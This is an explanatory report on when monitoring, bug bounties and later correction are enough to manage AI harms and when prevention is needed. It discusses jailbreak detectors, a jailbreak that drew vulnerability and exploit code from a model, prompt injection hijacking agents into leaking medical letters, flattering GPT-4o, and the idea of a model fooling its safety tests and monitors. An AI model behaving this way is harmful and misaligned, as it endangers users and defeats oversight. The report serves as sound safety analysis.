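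The experiment measured how well the defences worked after an update, but not how long a developer would take to discover a jailbreak. Peng and colleagues assumed that the developer could recognise a successful attack after the answer had reached the user. They warned that rapid response may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. Rapid response is better suited to misuse that takes many conversations, because the developer has time to step in.

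Piet and colleagues studied how well jailbreak detectors work over time, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from 2023. A detector they trained on the first month's data initially missed 0.2% of jailbreaks, but nine months later it missed 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with about one false alarm per 1,000 harmless requests.

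This works when jailbreaks change gradually. If the detector misclassifies a completely new attack as harmless, it then trains on that mistake. To catch such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second method, which checks whether a suspicious prompt also makes a model answer other harmful questions. It found some attacks that the first detector missed, but it was less accurate overall. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, which is unlikely to stay true for long in a popular product.

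*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that tries to detect new attacks by looking for prompts that differ from its training data. The filter reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, but it can only adapt to attacks that look unusual. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter never reacted to two new categories of harmful misinformation because the messages looked like ordinary text.

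Ming and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence from a real product, a filter made by the security company Sangfor, where some of them work. Staff spend about two hours confirming each new threat and preparing at least 30 examples. AI agents then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training examples in five hours and check them in three. Retraining the filter takes another six hours. The process takes about 16 hours in total, or 24 if the filter needs a second stage of training. Staff previously needed 40 to 90 hours to do the work by hand.

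From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, so staff took over. It also can't yet handle attacks that develop over several messages.

A filter can be updated without blocking more harmless requests. In a test of role-play prompts, Sangfor's original filter blocked about 67% of the harmless ones. An updated version blocked about 2%, partly because its training data included harmless role-play as well as attacks.

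The 16 hours don't include discovering a threat or reviewing the new filter before release, so the system shortens T_fix but does much less to shorten T_detect. Sangfor could save a little more time by letting the system confirm threats, but it has people do this so that attackers can't easily feed the system false examples.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A shutdown can end users' exposure within hours, but restoring the service may take weeks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for more than 18 days in June 2026 because of US export controls.

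At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, three days after the release, Anthropic received a government order to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order didn't explain the security concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it believed the cause was a jailbreak. Amazon's researchers had found the technique and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one.

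Anthropic reported that several less capable models could do the same. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a model with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt the release of new frontier models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The case for an immediate suspension would have been much stronger if the technique had exposed hacking abilities that other models lacked, or if its scope had still been unknown.

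The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026) counts this as a 19-day suspension. Some US organisations could use Mythos 5 again earlier, after the government approved their access on 26 June. Customers who reached Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

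The length of the suspension is a poor measure of how long it takes to fix a jailbreak, because Anthropic trained its new classifier during the suspension but couldn't restore general access until the government agreed. Users' exposure to the jailbreak in Fable 5 ended when Anthropic suspended the model. If Anthropic's tests were right, though, an attacker could have continued the same work with another model that evening.

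Anthropic has since said it will begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, and that it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days, which helps staff investigate jailbreaks but has been unpopular with some customers.

### Copies that nobody can recall

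A developer cannot reliably shut down an open-weight model or impose a new filter on it. O'Brien and colleagues excluded these models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. Even if the developer publishes a corrected version, anyone with a copy of the old one can keep it and remove any separate filter that came with it.

Suppose the tax fault is in an open-weight model whose copies handle the same 100 million uses a day. On the fifth day, the people running the copies that handle 90% of those uses install a correction. The remaining copies still make ten mistakes a day, or 3,650 over the next year, about seven times as many as all the copies made before the correction.

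Uncontrolled copies can also make a hosted model harder to correct. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody leaks a company's model, and people use it to invent attacks on a second company's hosted model. The second company can't patch the holes fast enough, so it has to withdraw its own model.

### Customers who need the old version, or like it

Withdrawing a model is riskier when customers depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours because it posted toxic messages, and that Meta withdrew Galactica within three days because it invented facts. Few other products relied on either model by then. Withdrawing a model that has become part of hospital software or a power company's control room is much riskier and could cause deaths.

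The harm formula leaves out the useful service lost when a system is corrected. Shutting down the chatbot in the tax example would prevent 100 mistakes a day but also stop nearly 100 million other uses. A filter on questions about tax deadlines would be a much better choice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers arrange substitutes for essential customers in advance and sign contracts with customers that allow corrections. Otherwise, a cautious company may lose those customers to a competitor that keeps a dangerous model running.

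Some people may prefer the faulty version. The users who tried the flattering GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like it, so the rollback probably disappointed some of them. A business may want to keep an old version because it has tested its own software with that model and an update could break something. The developer can keep the old version available for these customers, but they will still be exposed to its faults.

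### AI toys and the companies behind them

Correction is harder still when the fault appears in a product that another company makes. In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that Kumma, a teddy bear that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, had discussed sexual fetishes with adult testers and told them where to find knives and matches. The next day, OpenAI and the toymaker, FoloToy, announced that the bear was coming off the market, according to The Independent's *AI-powered plushie pulled from shelves after giving advice on BDSM sex*. OpenAI also suspended FoloToy's access to its models.

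This was quick, but it affected only one toymaker. The following week, Landymore reported in *Amazon Still Selling Multiple OpenAI-Powered Teddy Bears* that Amazon was still selling several bears whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, including one from a brand called Ebloma. These bears didn't necessarily have the same fault, but OpenAI didn't answer when the publication asked whether they met its safety standards.

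Parents could not easily check for themselves. In January 2026, more than 100 organisations, experts and family members complained in a letter that buyers received little information about how AI toys work (Fairplay's *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies* (2026)). Fairplay, a child safety group, organised the letter with PIRG.

Later that year, PIRG tested seven AI toys and found that two gave sexually explicit information. NBC News got a plush cat, sold for children as young as three, to describe gang rape and executions in graphic detail. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* notes that adult researchers prompted the cat, so this was evidence of a fault and not of harm to a particular child. Common Sense Media, which reviews products for families, tested five more toys, and all failed. Amazon removed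 those five from its US store within five days of the first results becoming public, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon pulls most children’s AI toys and tightens rules for sellers*.

On 23 November, more than 150 groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI chatbot toys for children. Fairplay said on 2 December that Amazon was "far along" in removing most of them. Amazon had removed products from eight brands, including Ebloma, and now required toymakers to get approval before selling AI toys. These steps came more than a year after the report on Kumma, although Amazon had removed particular toys within days of testers naming them. The toymakers, the AI companies and Amazon could each correct part of the problem, which probably made it easier for each to leave it to the others.

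Amazon's decision didn't bind other shops. TechRadar's *Amazon acknowledges that AI toys for kids is a dangerous wild west* found that Best Buy still sold a toy from Miko, one of the eight brands, although Miko had added a way to switch the AI off. eBay had not taken similar action, according to Mint's *Chucky-like AI toys raise child safety fears*. New York's governor signed a five-year ban on selling AI toys to children on 24 November, but WPXI's *Amazon pulls AI toys until proven safe* (2026) reports that the ban takes effect after 90 days, which is after Christmas.

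Removing a toy from a shop also doesn't affect the toys that children already have. The groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay wanted them to notify past buyers and offer refunds. An AI company could do more in some cases, because many of these toys depend on hosted models. It could cut off a toymaker's access, which would stop its model from answering through all of that toymaker's toys at once, including those already sold. But the toymaker could then connect the toys to another company's model, or to an open-weight model that nobody can withdraw.

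## When is it better to learn from mistakes than to prevent them?

Learning from mistakes is better than preventing them when real use reveals faults that tests can't, and when the developer can stop a fault before it does much lasting harm. If a single mistake could do permanent damage, prevention is better, even though it delays a system that may turn out to be safe. Most people in the debate would accept both points, but they disagree about how dangerous the next model will be and how much anyone can learn without releasing it.

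### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

OpenAI releases a model, watches how people use it and applies the lessons to the next one, a practice it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, OpenAI explains that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers can't learn much from today's models because the dangerous one will be so different, so they can only practice for it by treating weak models with more caution than they seem to need.

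OpenAI now expects a series of models, each somewhat more useful than the last. If that is right, the current model is the best available evidence about the next one. Users discover unforeseen faults and misuses in a model only slightly more dangerous than its predecessor. Society also gets time to adapt. A school, for example, could change how it sets homework while chatbots still write mediocre essays.

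One release can also improve the tests for the next, because developers can build tests from its conversations, as Williams and colleagues did.

OpenAI qualified its argument by warning that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, especially if the training methods change. It also accepted that a future model's risks might outweigh its benefits. In that case, it might test the model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release something the model had developed instead of the model itself.

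The argument for iterative deployment depends heavily on each release being a small step. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that the approach works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's releases would fit this pattern (Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among several plausible jumps that have already happened. He supports iterative deployment for now, but he expects a jump at which existing safety methods stop working. Lessons from earlier models would then be least reliable, and the same increase in ability could make a failure of those methods more dangerous.

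### The dispute over GPT-2

Much of the argument about iterative deployment concerns GPT-2, a model that few people would now find useful. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, GPT-2 could write a few coherent paragraphs before it drifted into nonsense. OpenAI released a smaller version and held back the full one because, according to The Decoder, the company worried that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". OpenAI released the full model months later, and the large-scale abuse it had feared did not follow. In 2025 it called the episode an example of the "outsized caution" that came from expecting a sudden leap.

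Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, objected that this history was inaccurate. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which is what iterative deployment means. He wrote on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a leap. He was more concerned about the lesson OpenAI seemed to be drawing. Nolan reports that he thought the company was setting up a burden of proof under which concerns would be acted on only with overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

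Brundage makes the stronger historical argument, and OpenAI's chief executive has since conceded part of it. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. Caution also made sense because OpenAI was deciding whether to publish the model's parameters, which it couldn't have recalled afterwards. thezvi argues that the point of releasing in stages is to find out whether a model is dangerous while the developer can still switch it off.

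The fact that GPT-2 did little harm is weak evidence that delaying its full release was a mistake. If a developer delays ten systems, each with a 20% chance of being harmful, about eight of the delays will look pointless afterwards, but the developer can't know in advance which eight.

According to thezvi, iterative deployment is good only if the developer also uses it to work out when to stop. OpenAI has moved some way towards this. Altman expects periods in which developers and governments must solve serious safety problems before going further. Writing for the company in September, Lehane (2026) said in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that confidence in safety "must increasingly set the pace" of AI progress, and that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month.

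### Designing hazards out first

Safety engineers usually try to prevent harm first. Under the US Department of Defense's standard MIL-STD-882E (2012), engineers should eliminate a hazard through design if they can. If they can't, they should alter the design to reduce the risk, then add protective devices, then warning devices, and rely on procedures and training last. A bank following this approach would ask whether its AI agent needs to be able to send payments abroad before asking how quickly staff could spot a bad payment.

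In many safety-critical industries, the company must also make a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas Brundage feared that OpenAI was putting it on the people who raised concerns.

Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". He said no other industry could do this. That is too strong, since drug companies also discover some side effects only after doctors begin to prescribe a drug. But a drug company must first complete clinical trials and persuade a regulator that the results are good enough.

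Hazards are hard to design out of a general chatbot. An explanation of how a poison affects the heart may help a nurse or a murderer, and engineers can't keep it from the murderer without also keeping it from the nurse. Engineers have more control over an agent because they choose its tools and permissions. For example, they can prevent an agent from emailing the payroll file by not giving it access to the file.

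OpenAI also borrows the engineering practice of layering defences, as aircraft makers and nuclear plants do. Suppose four defences each stop 90% of failures. If they fail independently, only one failure in 10,000 gets past all four. If the same failures get past every defence, the rate is one in ten. When the stakes are high, thezvi expects a rate closer to one in ten, because a model clever enough to fool its safety tests could probably fool its monitors too. He still favours layers, particularly against misuse and strange accidental faults, because the defences are less likely to fail together in those cases.

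### What is waiting worth?

Economists studied a similar choice long before AI companies faced it. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers whether to develop a natural area when the costs and benefits are uncertain. Developers who wait can still build next year, when they may know more, but nobody can restore a valley after it has been built over. Arrow and Fisher showed that keeping the choice open has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value, even for someone who cares only about the average result.

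Suppose a developer has an AI system that people could use for two periods. There is an 80% chance that it is safe and brings a benefit of 10 in each period. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful and does 30 of damage in each. If the developer releases it now, the expected value of the first period is:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2

Suppose the first period of use reveals whether the system is safe. If withdrawing a harmful system stops the damage, the second period is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If withdrawal doesn't stop the damage, perhaps because copies have spread, the second period is worth only 2. The developer could instead wait one period and run more tests.

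| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, and withdrawal stops the harm | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Release now, and withdrawal doesn't stop it | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait, and tests reveal the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, and tests reveal nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If tests would reveal the truth, the developer should release now when withdrawal works (a value of 10, against 8 for waiting) and wait when it doesn't (8, against 4 for releasing now). If tests would reveal nothing, releasing now is better in both cases, because waiting gives up a period of use and the developer learns nothing. The information from the tests is worth 6 because it avoids a 20% chance of 30 in damage, which raises the value of waiting from 2 to 8.

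Real tests and real monitoring are somewhere in between. Let q be the chance that tests detect a harmful system, and m the chance that monitoring detects it after release in time for withdrawal to stop the second period's harm. Waiting is worth 2 + 6q and releasing now is worth 4 + 6m, so waiting is better only when:

q − m > 1/3

If nobody can stop the harm (m = 0), the developer should wait if the tests have more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Fairly weak tests can therefore justify a delay when the harm is permanent. If monitoring has a 70% chance of ending the harm, even perfect tests can't justify a delay.

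These results also depend on the probability that the system is safe. With perfect tests, releasing now is better only if that probability is above 75% when withdrawal works, or above about 86% when it doesn't. The example uses 80%, which falls between the two. A developer who put the probability at 90% would release the system whether or not withdrawal works, and one who put it at 70% would wait in both cases.

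The developer might also release the system to a tenth of its users first. If that reveals whether the system is harmful, and both the benefits and the harm are a tenth as large, the plan is worth 7.6 even when the harm to those users continues. That is nearly as good as waiting for perfect tests and much better than a full release. But some harms don't shrink with the number of users. If a single user could cause the full 30 in damage in each period, and nobody could stop the damage, the same plan would be worth −3.2, which is worse than the 0 from never releasing the system.

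The example assumes that waiting is harmless, but developers run tests while they wait, and the break-in at Hugging Face began with a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the break-in as one of two developments that made stronger safeguards during training more urgent. If tests can hurt outsiders, the first period of waiting is worth less than 0, and a developer needs to secure its tests before it can count on the benefit of waiting.

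### Does information come from time or from use?

Two economic models of AI adoption reach opposite conclusions mainly because they make different assumptions about where information comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) model an economy in which firms in many sectors can switch to a new, faster-improving technology. The technology may prove dangerous, and if a disaster happens, some sectors that have adopted it can't switch back. In their main model, people grow more confident that the technology is safe as time passes without a disaster, regardless of how widely firms use it. Society therefore does best to adopt it slowly at first and faster later, beginning with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage.

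In this model, faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly if the potential damage grows in proportion to the technology's productivity. When a technology is improving quickly, most of its benefits are in the future, so society gives up relatively little by waiting to learn whether it is dangerous.

In the model, firms adopt the technology too quickly because they don't pay for all the damage they might cause. A single tax on the technology helps but generally isn't enough, since the right speed of adoption differs between sectors. A hospital and a games studio would pay the same tax, although a disaster in the hospital would be much worse.

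*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines what happens if people learn about AI's harms by using it. In that case, waiting teaches them little, and the harms are still there when they adopt it later. Gans finds that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, because problems come to light sooner and regulators can respond. The case for faster adoption is stronger if adoption is reversible.

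In the two-period example, Acemoglu and Lensman's model is closer to the case where waiting reveals the truth, and Gans's is closer to the case where it reveals nothing. The two models therefore contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A regulator could reasonably follow Gans for a fault that appears only when millions of people use a product, and Acemoglu and Lensman for a danger that researchers can measure in a laboratory.

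Gans's argument also supports a small release better than a fast one. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a one-in-a-million fault would very probably appear within an hour of a full release, and within about three days in a trial with 1% of the traffic. The developer would learn about the fault a little later in the trial, but far fewer people would encounter it before it was corrected. A larger release helps most when the harm is very rare or appears only across a whole population.

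If a competitor has already released a similar model, a developer could also learn a lot by waiting a few months, but only because the competitor's users took the risk. If every developer waited for another to go first, they would all learn as little as Gans assumes.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

A government can combine approving products in advance with correcting them afterwards. Emeric Henry, Marco Loseto and Marco Ottaviani (2022) study how to do this in *Regulation with Experimentation*. In their model, somebody first pays for tests and decides whether to adopt an activity or give up on it. After adoption, information continues to arrive, perhaps at a different speed, and enough bad news leads to the activity's withdrawal.

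A regulator can require approval in advance, order a product's withdrawal, or let the law hold a company liable for harm. The best choice depends on how much of the product's benefit goes to people other than its maker. If the product has large public benefits that its maker can't charge for, liability may discourage the maker from offering it at all, so the law should shield the company from liability. If those benefits are small, liability is useful because it discourages the company from experimenting too much when other people would bear the harm.

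Henry and colleagues also conclude that regulators should be lenient when they require approval. This makes sense if companies pay for their own tests, because a very strict standard could make a company abandon a useful product. A mistaken approval also matters less when the regulator can reverse it.

| Model | How people learn about harm | Can they undo adoption? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
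| Acemoglu and Lensman | As time passes, however widely firms use the technology | Only in some sectors | Adopt slowly at first, then faster |
| Gans | By using the technology | It varies, and reversibility strengthens the result | Adopt sooner, so that harms come to light |
| Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani | From costly tests first, then from use | Yes, by withdrawal | Approve leniently, and match liability to the product's wider benefits |

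In the third model, withdrawing a system ends future losses but doesn't repair past ones. The case for leniency is therefore weaker for a chatbot that gives fatal medical advice than for one that misquotes a refund policy, even if the regulator can withdraw both within an hour. Liability has a similar weakness, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $10 million has little more to lose from a $10 billion disaster than from a $10 million one.

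The three models are useful for identifying which facts would settle an argument, but none of them includes estimates of how much a particular AI system would teach its users or how much harm it would do.

### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described when a developer could rely on correcting an AI system's mistakes to align it, meaning to get it to do what people want. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions, and care only about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

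Suppose a retailer uses an AI system to sort a million customer emails. If the system sends ten complaints to the wrong department, staff forward them and nobody suffers much. Every night, engineers add the corrected examples to the training data and retrain the system. If it starts to misfile emails in Welsh, the problem will probably last only a few days and hardly affect its accuracy for the year.

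A low-stakes system can still be important. The retailer's system might save millions of pounds a year and remain low-stakes, provided no small group of emails accounts for much of that sum. Low stakes also require that AI systems cannot corrupt the training process or take resources from people faster than people can correct them. Otherwise, the first serious error could leave people unable to fix later ones.

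Christiano introduced the idea of a low-stakes setting to separate two research problems. In such a setting, a developer can tolerate occasional failures in unfamiliar situations, so the main remaining problem is finding a good objective, a measure of what the system should achieve. Retraining on a bad objective doesn't correct it and may make its effects worse, as happened with GPT-4o's flattery.

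### How one unrecoverable error breaks the guarantee

A simple result from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they make decisions, shows why low stakes matter. Suppose there are 1,000 possible rules for sorting the retailer's emails. One of them is always right, but nobody knows which. The system sorts each email as most of the remaining rules would. After each mistake, it discards every rule that gave the wrong answer, which is at least half of those left.

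After one mistake, at most 500 rules remain, then 250, then 125. After nine mistakes only the perfect rule can be left, so the system never makes a tenth. With N rules, the limit is:

number of mistakes ≤ log₂ N

Nick Littlestone (1988) analysed this method, known as the halving algorithm, in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*. The limit holds however many emails arrive, even if someone picks them to cause mistakes. If each mistake costs £2 to put right, the total can't exceed £18, which is less than 0.002p per email over a million emails.

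Slow retraining raises the total because it lengthens the exposure window. If the retailer receives 10,000 emails a day and retrains only at night, the system could repeat a mistake all day. In the worst case, it would make 90,000 mistakes over nine days, at a cost of £180,000.

Now suppose the system can also delete customers' accounts, and one wrong deletion could destroy records worth £1 million that nobody can recover. If L is the largest loss a single mistake can cause, the guarantee becomes:

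total loss ≤ L × log₂ N

The system still makes at most nine mistakes, but they could now lose the retailer up to £9 million in total. The result limits only the number of mistakes, so the first one could be a deletion. If that deletion put the retailer out of business, it would have no later emails to spread the loss over.

The system also can't learn from deletions it never makes, unless someone teaches it another way. The retailer could train it on simulated accounts, or require a person to approve every deletion. Approval would slow the work, but it would also reduce L, making the guarantee useful again.

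Real systems are harder than this example because usually no available rule is perfect and staff don't notice every mistake. Other results in online learning allow for imperfect rules by comparing the system with the best available rule. These results also assume a limit on the loss from each decision, so the same difficulty applies to them.

A system can perform well on average and still ruin someone's life. Average performance is therefore a reasonable test of a system that files email, where the losses from mistakes are small and fall on nearly everyone, but a bad test of one that gives medical advice.

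### Can better detection replace prevention?

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, have tried to prove that learning from mistakes can't replace preventing them when the harm is irreversible. The first chapter of their preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, considers an organisation that can limit the damage from its AI agent in three ways. It can review the agent's actions, make them easier to reverse, or prevent some by making them structurally impossible. For example, a company could deny its agent the permissions needed to delete a customer database.

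The proof depends on several assumptions:

- Enough review or reversal can reduce recoverable harm almost to zero.
- Only prevention reduces irreversible harm. Review and reversal have no effect on it.
- Every catastrophe costs at least a fixed sum, θ.
- The separate losses add up, and the organisation judges the agent by its average loss in the worst episodes, under the worst of a limited list of attack scenarios.

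If p is the chance of a catastrophe in that scenario and the organisation looks at the worst 1% of episodes, then without prevention:

average loss in the worst 1% ≥ θ × min(1, p / 0.01)

In the researchers' illustration, a catastrophe costs at least $50,000 and happens in about 0.59% of episodes. Catastrophes therefore make up about 59% of the worst 1% of episodes, where the average loss is at least about $29,500. The organisation will accept an average of only $2,500 in those episodes. Even unlimited spending on review and reversal can't reduce the loss to that level, because neither affects the catastrophes. The cheapest acceptable plan makes about 99% of the catastrophic actions impossible, even though prevention has a higher unit cost than review or reversal.

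This result is useful because an organisation can do the calculation before it deploys the agent, provided it can estimate p and θ. Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative values and describe estimating real ones as the main unsolved problem. Past records are a poor guide because catastrophes are rare and attackers change their methods.

The conclusion also follows largely from the second assumption, because if review can't affect irreversible harm, more review won't help. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the assumption won't hold for every system. If reviewers can block a catastrophic action with probability q, the lower limit on the loss shrinks to (1 − q) times its original size, and review can partly replace prevention.

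Reviewers would still have a very difficult job. In the illustration, they would have to block about 92% of catastrophic actions to bring the lower limit down to $2,500. Many catastrophes cost more than the minimum. Based on the simulated average loss of about $148,000, reviewers would have to block more than 98%.

Review can block an action only if it happens before the action is complete. Reading an agent's records the next morning is too late to stop a payment that left the bank overnight. If a monitor checks each payment before the bank sends it, it works as prevention, even if the company calls it monitoring. The theorem is therefore a much stronger argument against relying on bug bounties and after-the-fact review than against classifiers that act during a conversation.

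The second chapter of the paper extends the argument to many agents that run on the same model. If 1,000 companies used agents with unrelated faults, their losses would tend to average out. But a bad update to a shared model could make all the agents fail together, and adding more agents would not reduce that risk. This is also a problem for low-stakes alignment, because 1,000 individually minor decisions can do serious damage if they all go wrong in the same hour.

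Nagaraj and Lee recommend that designers keep the most dangerous irreversible actions away from the agent, for example by sending the riskiest irreversible payments through a separate process with its own authorisation. A bank could also hold every large payment for a day so that staff have time to cancel bad ones. This would make some otherwise permanent harm reversible, but honest customers would have to wait a day for their money.

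## For which harms are monitoring and bug bounties enough?

Monitoring and bug bounties are enough when no single failure does serious and permanent damage, somebody notices failures quickly, and the developer can still correct the system and repair the harm. A chatbot that misquotes a refund policy usually meets these conditions. Sexual images of real people, suicides and biological attacks don't, because correcting the system doesn't undo the worst of the harm.

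### Seven questions about a harm

A developer can check each condition before release. The table suggests a test for each.

| Question | A way to test it |
|---|---|
| Is the harm from each failure small? | Describe the worst thing one failure could do, and estimate its cost |
| Will somebody notice it soon? | Plant known faults and time how long staff take to find them |
| Can somebody trace it to the system? | Take some old complaints and try to find the conversations behind them |
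| Does the developer still control access? | Cut off a test customer and check that every copy stops answering |
| Does the correction work? | Repeat the failure after the fix, including from a new account |
| Will the people affected get a remedy? | Count how many of them the company could contact and afford to repay |
| Can many failures strike at once? | Work out how many people one bad update could reach in an hour |

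Planting faults is worth the trouble because a month without alarms could mean either that nothing went wrong or that nobody noticed.

A banned user's ability to return on a new account can matter just as much. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user for "gun violence activity and planning", and the company deactivated the account. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that the user opened a second account, which OpenAI says it didn't know about until after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, eight months later. Authorities identified the user as the shooter. Victims and their families have sued, alleging that OpenAI's investigators recommended telling the police but other staff overruled them. OpenAI disputes the plaintiffs' account of how it made the decision.

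Some of the conditions are necessary. The exposure window closes only if someone notices the fault and traces it to the system, the developer still controls the copies, and the correction works. The harm from any single failure must also not be both serious and irreparable, because even the fastest correction comes after the first failure.

Within those limits, a developer can make up for a weakness in one condition with strength in another. In the example of the wrong tax deadline, correcting the fault after five days and repaying 90% of the £40 fines left customers with a loss of £2,000. If the company repaid only half, it would have to correct the fault within one day to keep the loss the same. A company that can't tell which customers read the wrong deadline could offer to pay the fine of anyone who used the chatbot that week, though this would cost more.

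These trade-offs can become useless when many failures happen at once. If a bad update gave two million people the wrong deadline on the last day for filing, they would together owe £80 million in fines before anyone had time to react. Each fine would still be small, but the company might be unable to repay them all. It could reduce this risk by sending every update to 1% of users first.

When a product fails one of the tests, the developer may be able to change it rather than abandon it. For example, an agent that can delete files permanently could instead move them to a folder that keeps them for 30 days.

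### Verdicts for six kinds of harm

The verdicts below assume a hosted model, and all of them would be worse for an open-weight one.

| Harm | In favour of correcting it later | Against | Are the two methods enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or biased answers | Most errors are small, and the company can often repay or reconsider | Bias is hard to notice in one case, and some medical errors kill | Often, but not for dangerous medical advice |
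| Prompt injection | Hunters can stage attacks safely, and logs may show what an agent did | One hidden instruction can hijack many agents at once | Only if the agent can't do anything serious that nobody can undo |
| Sexual images of real people | Public images are easy to notice | Viewers can copy them, and nobody can recall every copy | No |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Dangerous conversations may continue for months, which leaves time to intervene | Nobody can repair a death | No, unless monitoring leads to help in time |
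| Help with biological weapons | An attack may take months to prepare | It could kill many people | No, though both methods can keep safeguards strong |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Some actions are harmless, and staff can stop the agent | Agents act quickly, together and sometimes before release | Only for minor actions, and only if monitoring begins during testing |

A chatbot's wrong answers can cause very different kinds of harm, so monitoring may be enough for some but not for others. On 14 October 2026 eight US states sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes allegations of both poor tax advice and dangerous medical advice. A taxpayer can often correct a return and get the money back, but a patient who follows bad advice may not recover. Monitoring could therefore be enough for tax questions, while the same chatbot could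 need much stricter testing by doctors for medical questions.

Whether monitoring and bug bounties are enough for bias in hiring depends mainly on whether someone compares results across groups of applicants before the employer fills the job. Correcting the system a year later helps only future applicants.

The harm from prompt injection depends more on the agent's permissions than on the attack. Suppose two AI assistants read the same email with a hidden instruction. One can only sort messages into folders, so it misfiles some and its owner spends ten minutes putting them back. The other can send messages, and it forwards five years of medical letters to a stranger. A bug bounty could help both developers find the weakness, but finding it after an attack is acceptable only for the first assistant, because the letters can't be made private again.

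### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, opened the image tools of its chatbot, Grok, to all users. People could give Grok a photograph of a real person and ask for a sexualised version, which Grok would post publicly on X, Musk's social network.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about three million sexualised images between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute. More than 20,000 of them appeared to show children, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits*.

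xAI introduced its first restriction on 8 January, when it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images but not what a subscriber could make. In mid-January it blocked users from generating pictures of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters tested Grok in early February and found that it still produced sexualised images, even when the user warned that the person hadn't consented (The Straits Times' *Virginia, Oregon sue Musk’s SpaceX*). The exposure window was therefore at least five weeks.

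The company says it acted promptly to tighten protections when it learned of the misuse. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November 2026, allege that it profited from the images and misled consumers about its safeguards. In its complaint, Virginia calls the weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". No court has yet decided whether that is fair. Slow detection is a poor explanation for the five weeks, because anyone could see the images on X. For the same reason, the company would have learned little from a bug bounty. Monitoring and bounties can't help much if a developer learns of a fault and doesn't correct it fully.

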